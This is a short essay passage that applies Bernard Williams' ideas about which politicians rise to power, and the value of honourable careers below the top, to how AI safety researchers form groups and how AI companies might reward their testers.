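### Who gets to the top

Williams thought it was not enough to describe good politicians, because political systems affect who rises. Ruthless people tend to do better when power changes hands irregularly. Constant publicity can make politicians more honest, but it can also make them hypocrites who compete to put out the first press release. He even saw some value in politicians forming a close group with its own standards, because a fairly decent group may keep out more ruthless rivals. AI safety researchers often form such groups, and whether this helps depends on which objections they allow one another to raise.

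He also worried that competition for the top jobs rewards ambition more than judgement, and he wanted honourable careers to be possible below that level. When the British politician R. A. Butler retired, some people called his career a failure, although he had held almost every major office except prime minister. AI safety will have the same problem if people count someone as successful only when she runs a company or influences a minister. An AI company could give its best tester the pay and standing of an executive, and the authority to delay a release, even if she doesn't want to be chief executive.
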